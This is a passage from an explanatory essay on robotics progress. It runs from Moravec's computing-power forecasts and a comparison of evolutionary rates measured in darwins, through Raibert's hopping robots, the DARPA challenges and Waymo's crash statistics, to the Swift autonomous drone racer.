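| Fourth | Human | 100 million | 2030–2040 | Reasons and generalizes |

His example is a robot that hits its elbow while chopping beef in a kitchen. A first-generation robot keeps hitting it until the owner finds the robot another place to work or the manufacturer changes the program. A second-generation robot's program has alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the left or right hand, and gives each a numerical weight. A collision lowers the weight of what the robot has just done, and finishing a task efficiently raises it, so the robot gradually switches hands. This is a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A third-generation robot practises in a simulation of the kitchen, where it can hit its elbow many times before it touches the real beef. The fourth generation adds programs that reason. For the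 first time, these programs have reliable information to work with, because the simulation already contains facts such as "the knife is on the countertop".

Moravec's schedule had computers going from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS in 30 years. That requires a doubling about every 2.1 years, which is slower than the yearly doubling of the 1990s. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 and allowed another ten years for the robots. The software was the larger task. He thought the simulators alone would occupy thousands of programmers, since a robot entering an unfamiliar kitchen has to know beforehand what a tap is and how hard to turn it.

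He again drew on evolution to explain why he expected the software to get written. He argued on Edge that every ancestor of humans had to survive in its own time, so the first vertebrates must have evolved into people through small steps that were each useful. He thought robots could develop in a similar way if each model sold well enough to fund the next, starting with vacuum cleaners and then machines with arms. "No great intellectual leaps should be required," he wrote, because trial and error would work where insight failed.

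Sales do select robots, but not necessarily for broad ability. Moravec writes in Scientific American that factory and warehouse customers in the 1980s and 1990s turned down mobile robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Six months without trouble was acceptable. Customers also lost interest when every change of route required a specialist. Moravec hoped that robots with better spatial awareness would meet the six-month standard, but a simple robot on a fixed route might meet it too. Most of the 10,000 mobile robots then at work followed wires under the floor.

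He assumed that greater computing power eventually brings human-level ability. He said this would be proved wrong if robots one day had enough computing power to match the whole brain and still lacked some animal or human skills. Someone would then have to find out what brains have that computers lack.

### Does more computing power bring more ability?

John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory where Moravec built his vision program, had doubts from the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he responded to a paper that made the same case. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the computing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He suspected that existing computers would be enough for human-level intelligence, and perhaps for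 vision, if somebody knew how to program them.

McCarthy also had a test in mind, based on the fact that a correct method still works on a slow computer, only more slowly. If human vision amounts to a thousand simple operations on each picture, and a PDP-10 needs 160 seconds for each operation, it can process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model would take nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision if one existed.

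This is a good objection to the claim that researchers already had the solutions and lacked only the power to run them, which Moravec had come close to making. It doesn't answer his more practical complaint that slow computers made ideas slow to test. He often needed tens of pictures to see whether a change to his program had helped, which took hours. Ideas that slowed the program by a factor of 10 or 100 would have taken days or weeks to test, too long for a researcher to find a good method soon. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase in processing power". Ten years later, in his *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publishing Moravec's book and called its extrapolations of computing power rather dull, "though not inaccurate". He wanted the book to be franker about its wishful thinking.

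The economist Hanson asked why, if computing power sets the pace of progress, one should not dismiss most researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have to wait 20 years for 100 million MIPS, while ten researchers with a supercomputer each would have it in 14. He didn't recommend the second plan, because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in that time. On this view, computing power sets the pace only when there are enough researchers.

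Hanson also asked whether a lack of computing power was limiting the skills in question. Many AI researchers had avoided Moravec's best cases, such as chess and speech recognition, because they seemed to depend on fast computers. Those researchers worked instead on problems where programs seemed to need more knowledge, which faster hardware doesn't supply. Moravec agreed that intelligence would require a great deal of stored knowledge as well as speed. He expected robots to gather it, since a robot has to deal with the physical world directly and can't leave that to its user.

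Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, said speed was "just one necessary condition" and the right structure was the other. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence with a brain only a thousand times smaller than a person's, when computers had been short by a factor of a hundred million. This shows at most that a large brain is necessary, not that it is sufficient. Elephants and sperm whales have bigger brains than people, as Moravec had pointed out in 1976. He suggested then that humans might not be the most intelligent animals individually and owed their position to culture. If so, brain size is a poor guide to what a species can do, and MIPS may be just as poor a guide to what a robot can do.

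### Engineers and natural selection

Moravec attributed the difference in speed to engineers' ability to look ahead and pass on what they learn. They can abandon a design on paper, take a motor from one industry and a camera from another, and look up how an eye works. A skill that one robot has learned can also be copied to a million others, whereas every animal has to learn for itself. Natural selection has none of these advantages. Gingerich (2001) writes in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process* that evolution has no "clairvoyant anticipation of a future" and works only with the genes and bodies of the present generation.

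But the more the two processes differ, the less we can learn from evolution about the route engineering will take. Moravec cited evolution to show that a gradual path exists, and one did exist for animals. Each step on that path produced an animal that could feed and reproduce, which a robot doesn't need to do. Engineers can also build things that could not have evolved. "Not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution," McCarthy remarked in 1976. He rejected Moravec's argument that animals' use of neural networks is a reason to use them in machines.

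Moravec's other favourite comparison was with flight. Birds and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it. He wrote that with a strong enough engine, even a roof shingle will fly. Within decades, aircraft surpassed birds in speed, height and load, but airliners still can't land on a branch or find their own food. Engines were enough to achieve the parts of flight that people wanted, but not to match everything a bird can do.

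The slowness of evolution is also a poor measure of how hard brains are to improve, since evolution is not directed toward improving them. McCarthy noted that life apparently spent most of its two billion years as simple organisms, perhaps as single cells that had not yet evolved sex. A larger brain uses more energy, and selection favours it only where the benefit outweighs the extra energy used.

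Gingerich gives a model of how fast sustained selection could work. In it, tall people have slightly more children, and average height rises by about a centimetre, or 0.5 per cent, in one generation. At that pace height would double in 139 generations, or roughly 3,500 years. Nobody expects this to happen, because great height would become a burden and the genetic variation might run out. But the calculation suggests that evolution could have doubled the size of a brain in much less than the 15 million years in Moravec's ratio. Doubling it probably brought no advantage for nearly all of that time.

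### The comparison in darwins

Moravec's ratio sets brain mass against computing power. Comparing a robot's performance with the evolution of an animal requires a unit that works for any measurable trait, and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had proposed one. Haldane (1949), in *Suggestions as to quantitative measurement of rates of evolution*, introduced the darwin, which is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) per million years:

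rate in darwins = ln(later value ÷ earlier value) ÷ time in millions of years

Because of the logarithm, only proportional change counts. A bone that grows from 1 to 2 centimetres scores the same as one that grows from 10 to 20 in the same time. Haldane found that horses had evolved at about 0.04 darwins, measured over intervals of 5 to 14 million years. *Quantification of evolutionary change* (Carr, 2005) gives a faster example from human ancestors, whose braincase grew from 850 to 1,330 cubic centimetres in a million years. The ratio is 1.56 and its logarithm is 0.45, so the rate was about 0.45 darwins.

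Moravec's rate for nervous systems, a doubling every 15 million years, equals ln(2) ÷ 15, or 0.046 darwins, which is close to Haldane's rate for horses. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows at about 460,000 darwins.

Running robots improved even faster. The winning time in a half-marathon for humanoid robots fell from 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds in 2025 to 50 minutes 26 seconds in 2026. The ratio of these times is 3.19, and ln(3.19) is 1.16. Since darwins measure change per million years, this one-year improvement is a rate of about 1.16 million darwins, or 25 million times that of the nervous systems.

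If an animal doubles in every dimension, its volume grows eightfold, so its rate of change in darwins is three times as high when measured by volume as by height. A factor of three hardly matters here. Gingerich prefers a unit he named the haldane, which measures change per generation against the spread of the trait within the population, because selection acts on that spread. Robots have no equivalent, because a design team can change a motor without relying on variation among existing robots.

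### Why the length of the interval matters

Gingerich also showed that measured rates of evolution fall as the interval lengthens, and Carr's figures fit this pattern. European sparrows taken to North America changed in size by only 1 per cent over a century, but this is a rate of 100 darwins, more than 200 times the rate for the human braincase over a million years.

Suppose, for example, that the beaks in a population grow 1 per cent longer in wet years and shrink back in dry ones. The rate over one year is about 10,000 darwins. After a million years the beaks are still within 1 per cent of their original length, so the rate over the whole period is at most 0.01 darwins. The one-year rate is at least a million times the long-term rate, even though both describe the same population in the same environment. The difference comes entirely from the length of time over which the change is measured.

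Gingerich tested the effect on data from D. S. Falconer, who had bred laboratory mice for 23 generations. Falconer selected some lines for large size and some for small, and left control lines to breed without selection. Gingerich calculated the rate of change over every possible interval from 1 generation to 23. In the lines selected for large size, making the interval ten times longer lowered the typical rate by about 40 per cent. In the control lines, where size fluctuated, the same increase in interval lowered the rate by about 85 per cent. Rates from living populations and from fossils also fall steeply as the interval grows, as expected if most traits move back and forth within narrow limits.

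Part of the fall is arithmetic. In *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, De Lisle and Svensson (2025) point out that a rate is a change divided by a time, so plotting it against time will nearly always give a falling curve. In six published data sets, differences in interval length alone accounted for over 99 per cent of the relationship. They don't take the curves as evidence that evolution itself slows down, and they suggest looking at how much change accumulates instead. On that measure, the robots' speed doubled 1.7 times from 2025 to 2026, and nervous-system mass doubled more than 30 times over Moravec's half-billion years.

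Running robots resemble Falconer's selected mice more than his controls, because engineers keep working toward the same goal and still know how to build last year's model. Their rate of improvement should therefore fall more gently with time, but it must still fall. If robots had gained speed by a factor of 3.19 every year for the 20 years before 2026, the best of them in 2006 would have moved at about half the speed at which a fingernail grows, yet running robots already existed by then. If the same pace continued after 2026, the winner in 2028 would finish the half-marathon in five minutes, at 255 kilometres an hour.

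Figures for longer periods are accordingly lower. The computing power available to AI programs grew at about 780,000 darwins from 1990 to 1998, but at 164,000 from 1960 to 1998, because the longer period includes the thirty years at 1 MIPS. For movement, one possible starting point is the Stanford Cart, which Moravec says covered 30 metres in five hours, though he gives 20 metres elsewhere. With either figure, the rate of increase from the Cart's speed to that of the half-marathon winner 47 years later is about 180,000 darwins. This overstates the robots' progress, since the Cart had wheels and spent nearly all its time computing. An early running machine would be a fairer starting point. If one had managed a slow jog of 2 metres a second in 1986, the rate over the next 40 years would be about 31,000 darwins.

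Matching the intervals as closely as these examples permit changes the ratio enormously:

| Animals | Darwins | Robots | Darwins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin's finches after a drought, about a year | 25,000 | Half-marathon winners, one year | 1,160,000 | About 46 |
| Sparrows, 100 years | 100 | Imagined jogger of 1986 to the 2026 winner, 40 years | 31,000 | About 310 |
| Sparrows, 100 years | 100 | Stanford Cart to the 2026 winner, 47 years | 180,000 | About 1,800 |
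| Largest nervous systems, 500 million years | 0.046 | Half-marathon winners, one year | 1,160,000 | About 25 million |

The finches and sparrows are well-known cases of rapid change, so the robots would be further ahead of an average population. However, the robots are also drawn from the winners. They improved faster than the animals on every line, but they were millions of times faster only on the last, which compares one year with half a billion. No fair ratio is available for such long periods, because people have been building robots for less than a hundred years.

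## 1980 to 2026: driving and walking on unprepared ground

From 1980 onwards, engineers built legged robots and cars that kept moving over unprepared ground. These machines had to react faster than the Stanford Cart, which could stand still for ten minutes while its program calculated the next move. A robot that hops on one leg falls over within about a second if its controller does nothing, and a car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres in that time. The first convincing demonstrations came decades before any of these robots was dependable enough to sell or hire out.

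### Raibert's hopping machines

Most earlier walking machines had four or six legs and kept at least three feet on the ground, so they could stop at any moment without falling. Marc Raibert, an engineer then at Carnegie Mellon University, built one with a single springy leg, which had to balance all the time. *Experiments in Balance With a 2D One-Legged Hopping Machine* describes a controller with three separate parts:

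- Hopping height. The leg contained an air spring, and the controller added a fixed push at each bounce. High hops lose more energy on landing than low ones, so the height settled where the loss equalled the push.
- Forward speed. The controller chose where to put the foot down before each landing.
- Body attitude. While the foot was on the ground, friction held it in place and the hip could turn the body upright against it. The rule had the same form as the one for the elbow described earlier.

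The rule for forward speed is the least obvious. In Raibert's formulation it is:

distance of foot ahead of hip = ½ × speed × contact time + k × (speed − desired speed)

If the machine travels at 2 metres a second and its foot stays down for 0.2 seconds, the body moves 0.4 metres during the contact. When the foot lands 0.2 metres ahead of the hip, the body spends half the contact behind the foot, which slows it, and half in front, which speeds it up again, so the speed stays the same overall. If the desired speed is 1.5 metres a second and k is 0.1 seconds, the foot lands another 5 centimetres ahead and the machine slows down.

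Each of the controller's three parts worked independently and corrected for the side effects of the other two as it would for a knock from outside. This was enough for the machine to hop on the spot, run, and leap over small obstacles. It reached 2.7 miles an hour (1.2 metres a second), according to *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, Raibert's report to his military funders for 1981 and 1982.

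A boom held this machine in a vertical plane, so it could fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. *Experiments in Balance With a 3D One-Legged Hopping Machine* extends the same three parts to a successor that ran on an open floor without physical support, though hoses and cables still supplied its power and connected it to a computer. It reached about 2.2 metres a second, close to the speed of the imagined 1986 jogger in the comparison with evolution above. A two-legged machine from Raibert's laboratory, again on a boom, reached 5.9 metres a second by about 1990.

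The winner of the 2026 humanoid half-marathon averaged 7 metres a second, only 18 per cent faster than the earlier robot. Over the 36 years between them, running speed improved at under 5,000 darwins, compared with over a million from 2025 to 2026 alone. Speed understates the progress, because the newer robot carried its own power and kept up its pace for 21 kilometres instead of a few laps. Most of what engineers gained in those years was endurance and freedom from the boom and hoses.

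Raibert's machines are also partial evidence against Moravec's view that robots chiefly lacked computing power. Three short rules running on a computer of the early 1980s were enough to keep them balanced. But the machines had no cameras and no information about the ground ahead, so they needed a flat floor and an operator to choose their speed and direction.

### The Robotics Challenge of 2015

In June 2015, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in California to test how far legged robots had come. The contest was a response to the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where radiation kept workers away from equipment they needed to reach. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks: drive a small vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a job the organisers had kept secret,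 get past rubble and climb some stairs.

About two dozen teams took part, and three completed all eight tasks. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes 28 seconds, or about five and a half minutes a task. It had wheels at its knees and feet, so it could kneel and roll wherever the floor was smooth. The third-placed robot, CHIMP, had tracks on its limbs. Both robots therefore avoided walking for much of the course.

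Many of the others fell. Safety ropes had caught falling robots in the December 2013 trials, according to Robohub, but ropes were not allowed in the finals. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes one robot that apparently never recovered from a fall in the first hours, another that was carried away on a stretcher, and a third that leaked hydraulic fluid after it fell while getting out of the vehicle. The third was an Atlas, a humanoid used by several teams and made by Boston Dynamics, the company Raibert had founded. According to ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, one team judged that the Atlas was too top-heavy, and its arms too weak, to get up reliably.

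Remote human operators identified the door handle for these robots, chose the next action and often corrected the movement. *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015) describes advanced rescue robots that were still stopped by a doorknob. One reason was that DARPA restricted the radio link to imitate a disaster site, so operators received sparse and delayed information. An operator might see that a robot was tilting only after it was too late to help, so the robot had to keep its own balance.

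The teams divided the work between robot and operator in different ways. According to The Robot Report, KAIST wrote software for a slow connection, while the second-placed team, IHMC, let an operator take over when the robot was stuck or likely to run into trouble. *No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, 2015) describes a controller that watched for signs of impending disaster, stopped the robot and let a human supervisor decide what to do. That robot avoided falls, but operators made mistakes too. According to the lessons ASME reports, research on better interfaces would do more than any other research to improve performance at low cost.

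In the same lessons, the team wrote that "even drunk people are smart enough to use nearby supports," but the robots didn't use them. Holding a rail makes it physically easier to stay up but complicates control, because the weight now passes through a hand as well as two feet, and the program has to calculate how much each should carry. Engineers had avoided the extra calculation by keeping the robots' hands off everything.

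### From an empty motorway to a desert race

Cars don't fall over, so driving is an easier test of perception than walking. Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich fitted a five-tonne Mercedes van with cameras, and in 1987 the van drove itself along an empty stretch of motorway at up to 96 kilometres an hour. Eight years earlier, the Cart had averaged about 4 metres an hour.

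Faster computers explain only part of this. The Cart's program searched each set of pictures for whatever patches it could find, while Dickmanns's program kept a running estimate of the van's position and the road's curve. It used the estimate to predict where the lane edges would appear in the next picture, and searched only there. It then corrected the estimate by a rule known as a Kalman filter:

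new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

If the program predicts that the lane edge is 1.8 metres to the left, the camera measures 2 metres and the gain is 0.25, the new estimate is 1.85 metres. The filter recalculates the gain at each step, and gives the camera measurement more weight when the prediction is uncertain.

In 1995 a Mercedes saloon with a later version of this system drove from Munich to Denmark and back, more than 1,600 kilometres, in ordinary traffic at up to 175 kilometres an hour. It went as far as 158 kilometres without human help, but on average the person at the wheel intervened about every 9 kilometres. The motorway was also close to a prepared setting, since it had painted lanes, gentle curves and no pedestrians.

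DARPA's first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, required vehicles to drive themselves without lanes to follow. It offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle was fastest along a desert route in the American south-west, but nobody won.

| Race | Course | Starters | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004, desert | 229 km | 15 | 0 | 12 km (Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon) |
| October 2005, desert | 212 km | 23 | 5 | 6 h 54 min (Stanley, Stanford) |
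| November 2007, streets of a former air base | 96 km | 11 | 6 | 4 h 10 min (Boss, Carnegie Mellon) |

Sandstorm got stuck on an embankment in 2004 after covering 5 per cent of the course. Nineteen months later an improved Sandstorm came second, a few minutes behind Stanley. The vehicle was much the same, so most of the difference must have come from sensors, software and testing.

Stanley illustrates these improvements. Five laser scanners on its roof measured the distance to the ground ahead, and the car combined these measurements into a map of the terrain as it moved. But a car on a rough track pitches constantly. If its estimate of its own tilt is wrong by 1 degree, a point 20 metres away appears 35 centimetres too high or too low. Flat ground then looks like a step, and a car that braked every time this happened would never finish the course.

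Stanford dealt with this by estimating the error as well as the height. A filter related to Dickmanns's combined satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel speeds to estimate the car's position and tilt. When two laser points differed in height, the program calculated the probability that the difference was real, given how much the estimate could have drifted between the two measurements. It marked an obstacle only if that probability was high enough. To set the thresholds, the team had a person drive the car and labelled the ground under the wheels as safe. The team reported that false obstacles fell from 12.6 per cent of the drivable ground to 0.002 per cent.

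Stanley's lasers were useful only to about 25 metres, which limited its speed. With gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs 15 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour but 35 metres from 60. Stanley therefore used a camera to find road further ahead. Its program sampled the colours of ground the lasers had found to be smooth, then searched the camera image for similar colours beyond their range. It kept updating these samples as the light and the surface changed, so nobody had to describe a road in advance.

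The 2005 course still had no moving traffic, and each team received the route as a dense list of coordinates shortly before the start. In the 2007 race, the robot cars had to obey California traffic law while driving among each other and about 50 vehicles driven by people. Six of the eleven robot cars finished, and two collided at low speed. Google hired several leading competitors for the driverless car project it began in 2009, which later became Waymo.

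### Driverless cars and human drivers

Raw crash counts are a poor measure of Waymo's safety. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 crashes in six months, but companies have to report contacts so slight that no human driver would call the police. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour.

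Waymo publishes the largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of the distance people drive in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. Waymo weights each district by the miles its own cars drive there, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police.

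Both sides of the comparison count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Americans have 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a company's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make its cars look about 70 per cent worse than they are.

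The newest independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), uses another method. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, read Waymo's description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors. They counted doubtful cases as reportable. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower (ratio 0.32, 95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40).

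The table compares the two sets of results. A ratio of 1 means the same number of crashes per mile as human drivers. Waymo's columns count crashes in which anyone was hurt, except in the rows on serious injury and death. The IIHS column includes crashes without injury, except in the first and last rows.

| Crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo's count | Ratio | IIHS ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
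| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 | No figure |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59), side and angle impacts |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 0.52 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 0.14 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
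| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |
| Fatal | No figure | No figure | No figure | 0 crashes, about 1 expected |

The two sources agree closely on injuries. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the IIHS intervals include 1 because they are based on one, three and one crashes respectively. Waymo's later figures show large reductions for all three groups, but no independent study covering that many miles has yet confirmed them. Serious injuries are also rare, so chance alone could easily produce a count of three crashes when the true average is 1 or 8. Even an average of 8.8, the top of the usual 95 per cent range for a count of three, would be 85 per cent below the human figure.

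Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would bring about one, with a one-in-three chance of none, and 271 million miles would bring about six. Zero crashes over the longer distance would be hard to put down to chance, but two or three would not. The count also includes every fatal crash a car is involved in, whoever caused it. *Data* (2026), a news report from Arizona, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit him and drove off. Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it lacks the miles to detect a difference.

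Waymo's figures show the least improvement in front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front, but it can do much less to avoid being hit from behind. In the two-vehicle crashes of this kind that Teoh and colleagues counted, Waymo's car hit the other vehicle twice and was hit 13 times. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found the same pattern across all the companies that report to the government. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, while the average for human drivers is by definition 100. The study doesn't use mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish any, but it can't measure how often their cars crash.

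### Objections to the comparison

About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any airbag inflated were also down by 82 per cent. This is a strong reply, especially because Waymo didn't raise the human airbag figure to account for unreported crashes.

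The choice of benchmark has a larger effect. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Waymo weights its figure towards the dense districts where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland and the suburbs. As a result, the two studies rank the cities differently. San Francisco is one of Waymo's best results, with 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, but the overall crash rate there in the IIHS study was only 35 per cent below the human one. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may be responsible.

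Waymo's advantage is smaller under less favourable assumptions, but it remains. Without the correction for unreported crashes, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67, which includes injuries too slight for a police report, is still 47 per cent below the lower human figure of 1.27.

Another complaint is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and people in old cars without automatic braking. Teoh and colleagues accept that they compared Waymo with how people do drive, not with how well they could. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The objection about old cars has a better answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational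 Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for recent human-driven models. Waymo's claims were 86 per cent lower for property damage and 90 per cent lower for injury.

Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, against 8 per cent for human drivers, and that slower crashes do less harm. Waymo's weighting by district removes some of this difference, but it can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five cities has much snow. The best evidence that the results extend beyond a few familiar streets comes from new places such as Atlanta, where Waymo (2026) reported 86 per cent fewer injury crashes over its first 5.4 million miles. These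 results don't cover other companies' cars, and both studies leave out freeways.

When a car can't interpret a situation, it can also request information from a remote person. By the definition used here, the car is still autonomous as long as that person doesn't steer it, and Waymo cites an outside audit that reached the same conclusion. But the crash rates are for cars with this help available, so they don't show how safe the cars would be without it.

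Although Waymo wrote its own safety research, its crash reports are public, a federal regulator can punish omissions, and journals have reviewed its methods. The IIHS study checks the crashes independently but relies on Waymo's mileage figures. If the true mileage were half the stated figure, the crash rate in the IIHS study would double but still be about 37 per cent below the human rate. The study's method also won't scale, because three researchers cannot keep reading every report as the fleet grows.

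Crash rates leave out some failures. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, argues in Infobae's report that summary figures play down unusual cases and traffic jams. US drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, but the school district in Austin recorded 19 cases in which a Waymo didn't, once while a pupil was crossing. These violations don't appear in crash data unless the car hits someone. Waymo changed the software and recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the change had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

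Floods and roadworks caused similar trouble. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded section of road, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Regulators estimated that all of them had the defect, because they run the same software. The shared software also let Waymo send them all a temporary fix on the day of the incident. Human drivers rarely need practice to recognize a closed road, but Waymo's cars drove past closure signs into construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company suspended freeway service in May and later issued a recall.

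### From demonstration to dependable service

| Year | Event | Years since 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Dickmanns's van drives on an empty motorway | 0 |
| 1995 | Munich to Denmark and back, with frequent human help | 8 |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish the desert race | 18 |
| 2007 | Six vehicles finish the race in traffic | 20 |
| 2018 | Waymo begins charging for rides, mostly with a safety driver | 31 |
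| 2020 | Waymo opens a driverless service to the public in Phoenix | 33 |
| 2024 | Waymo's researchers publish lower crash rates over 7.1 million miles | 37 |
| 2026 | The IIHS study finds lower crash rates over 50 million miles | 39 |

The lag between demonstration and public driverless service was 33 years counting from Dickmanns's van, or 13 counting from the 2007 race. An independently measured safety advantage came six years after the service began.

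Much of the delay before 2020 came from the need to make cars more reliable for a safe service than for a single good run. The 1995 car needed a person to intervene about every 9 kilometres, while human drivers in the IIHS data went about 400,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes. An intervention is much less serious than a crash, but a car with no one at the wheel has to handle nearly all the situations in which the 1995 car needed help.

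The delay after 2020 came instead from the number of miles needed to measure safety. Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, a distance over which human drivers would average 0.3 crashes. Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million miles. Human drivers would average about four, but they would have two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time, so the result could have been luck. The fleet had to grow and keep operating without a disaster before anyone could tell whether it was safer than human drivers. In October 2023 a car from the rival company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise's driverless service ended that month.

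Walking robots took about as long to reach customers. Boston Dynamics put its four-legged robot Spot on general sale in 2020, about 36 years after Raibert's hopper first crossed an open floor. Customers use it mainly to carry cameras and other sensors around industrial sites, including up and down stairs. No regulator collects reports of its falls, so there is no public record for comparing its reliability with that of a person on the same rounds.

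## 2022 to 2026: robots against expert humans in racing, table tennis and surgery

Measuring whether driverless cars are safer than people took tens of millions of miles of driving, because crashes are rare. A race or a table tennis match gives a result in minutes, and rankings show who the best humans are, so researchers can use sport to compare robots with experts instead of average people. Between 2022 and 2026, autonomous drones beat champion pilots and then narrowly lost to one, while a robot arm that had lost to professional table tennis players later beat most of the professionals it played. Surgical robots had narrower successes, mainly on pig tissue.

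### Swift

Drone racers fly small four-propeller aircraft through a course of gates. Human pilots wear headsets showing live video from the drone's camera, so they see the course from the same viewpoint as an autonomous drone. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed of autonomous drones in the main academic competition rose from 0.6 metres a second in 2016 to 2.5 in 2019. A competition with more prize money produced an average of 6.8 metres a second in 2019, but its two best teams still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot.

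Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe the drone that closed this gap, called Swift. It works in three steps:

1. One program estimates how the drone has moved from its camera images and motion sensors. Another finds the corners of the gates in the image and works out the drone's position from a map of the course.
2. A Kalman filter, the method Dickmanns used in his van, combines the two estimates.
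3. A neural network converts the result into a total thrust and three rates of rotation. A human pilot gives the same commands with the control sticks.

The network was trained in simulation with reinforcement learning. It was rewarded for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, because a drone that loses sight of the gates soon loses track of its position.

A controller trained only in this way performed poorly on the real drone. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone around the real course while motion-capture cameras in the room recorded its exact position, then compared the recordings with the simulation. Errors in the simulated flight were largely repeatable, so the researchers corrected each simulated moment using the most similar recorded moments. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position varied at random, so the researchers added random errors of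 a realistic size to the simulation. They then trained the network further in the corrected simulation. During the races, Swift used only its onboard sensors and computer.

Swift raced three champions over three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, 15 of 25 in all. If they had been evenly matched, Swift would have had about a one-in-five chance of winning at least 15, so these wins alone are weak evidence that it was better.

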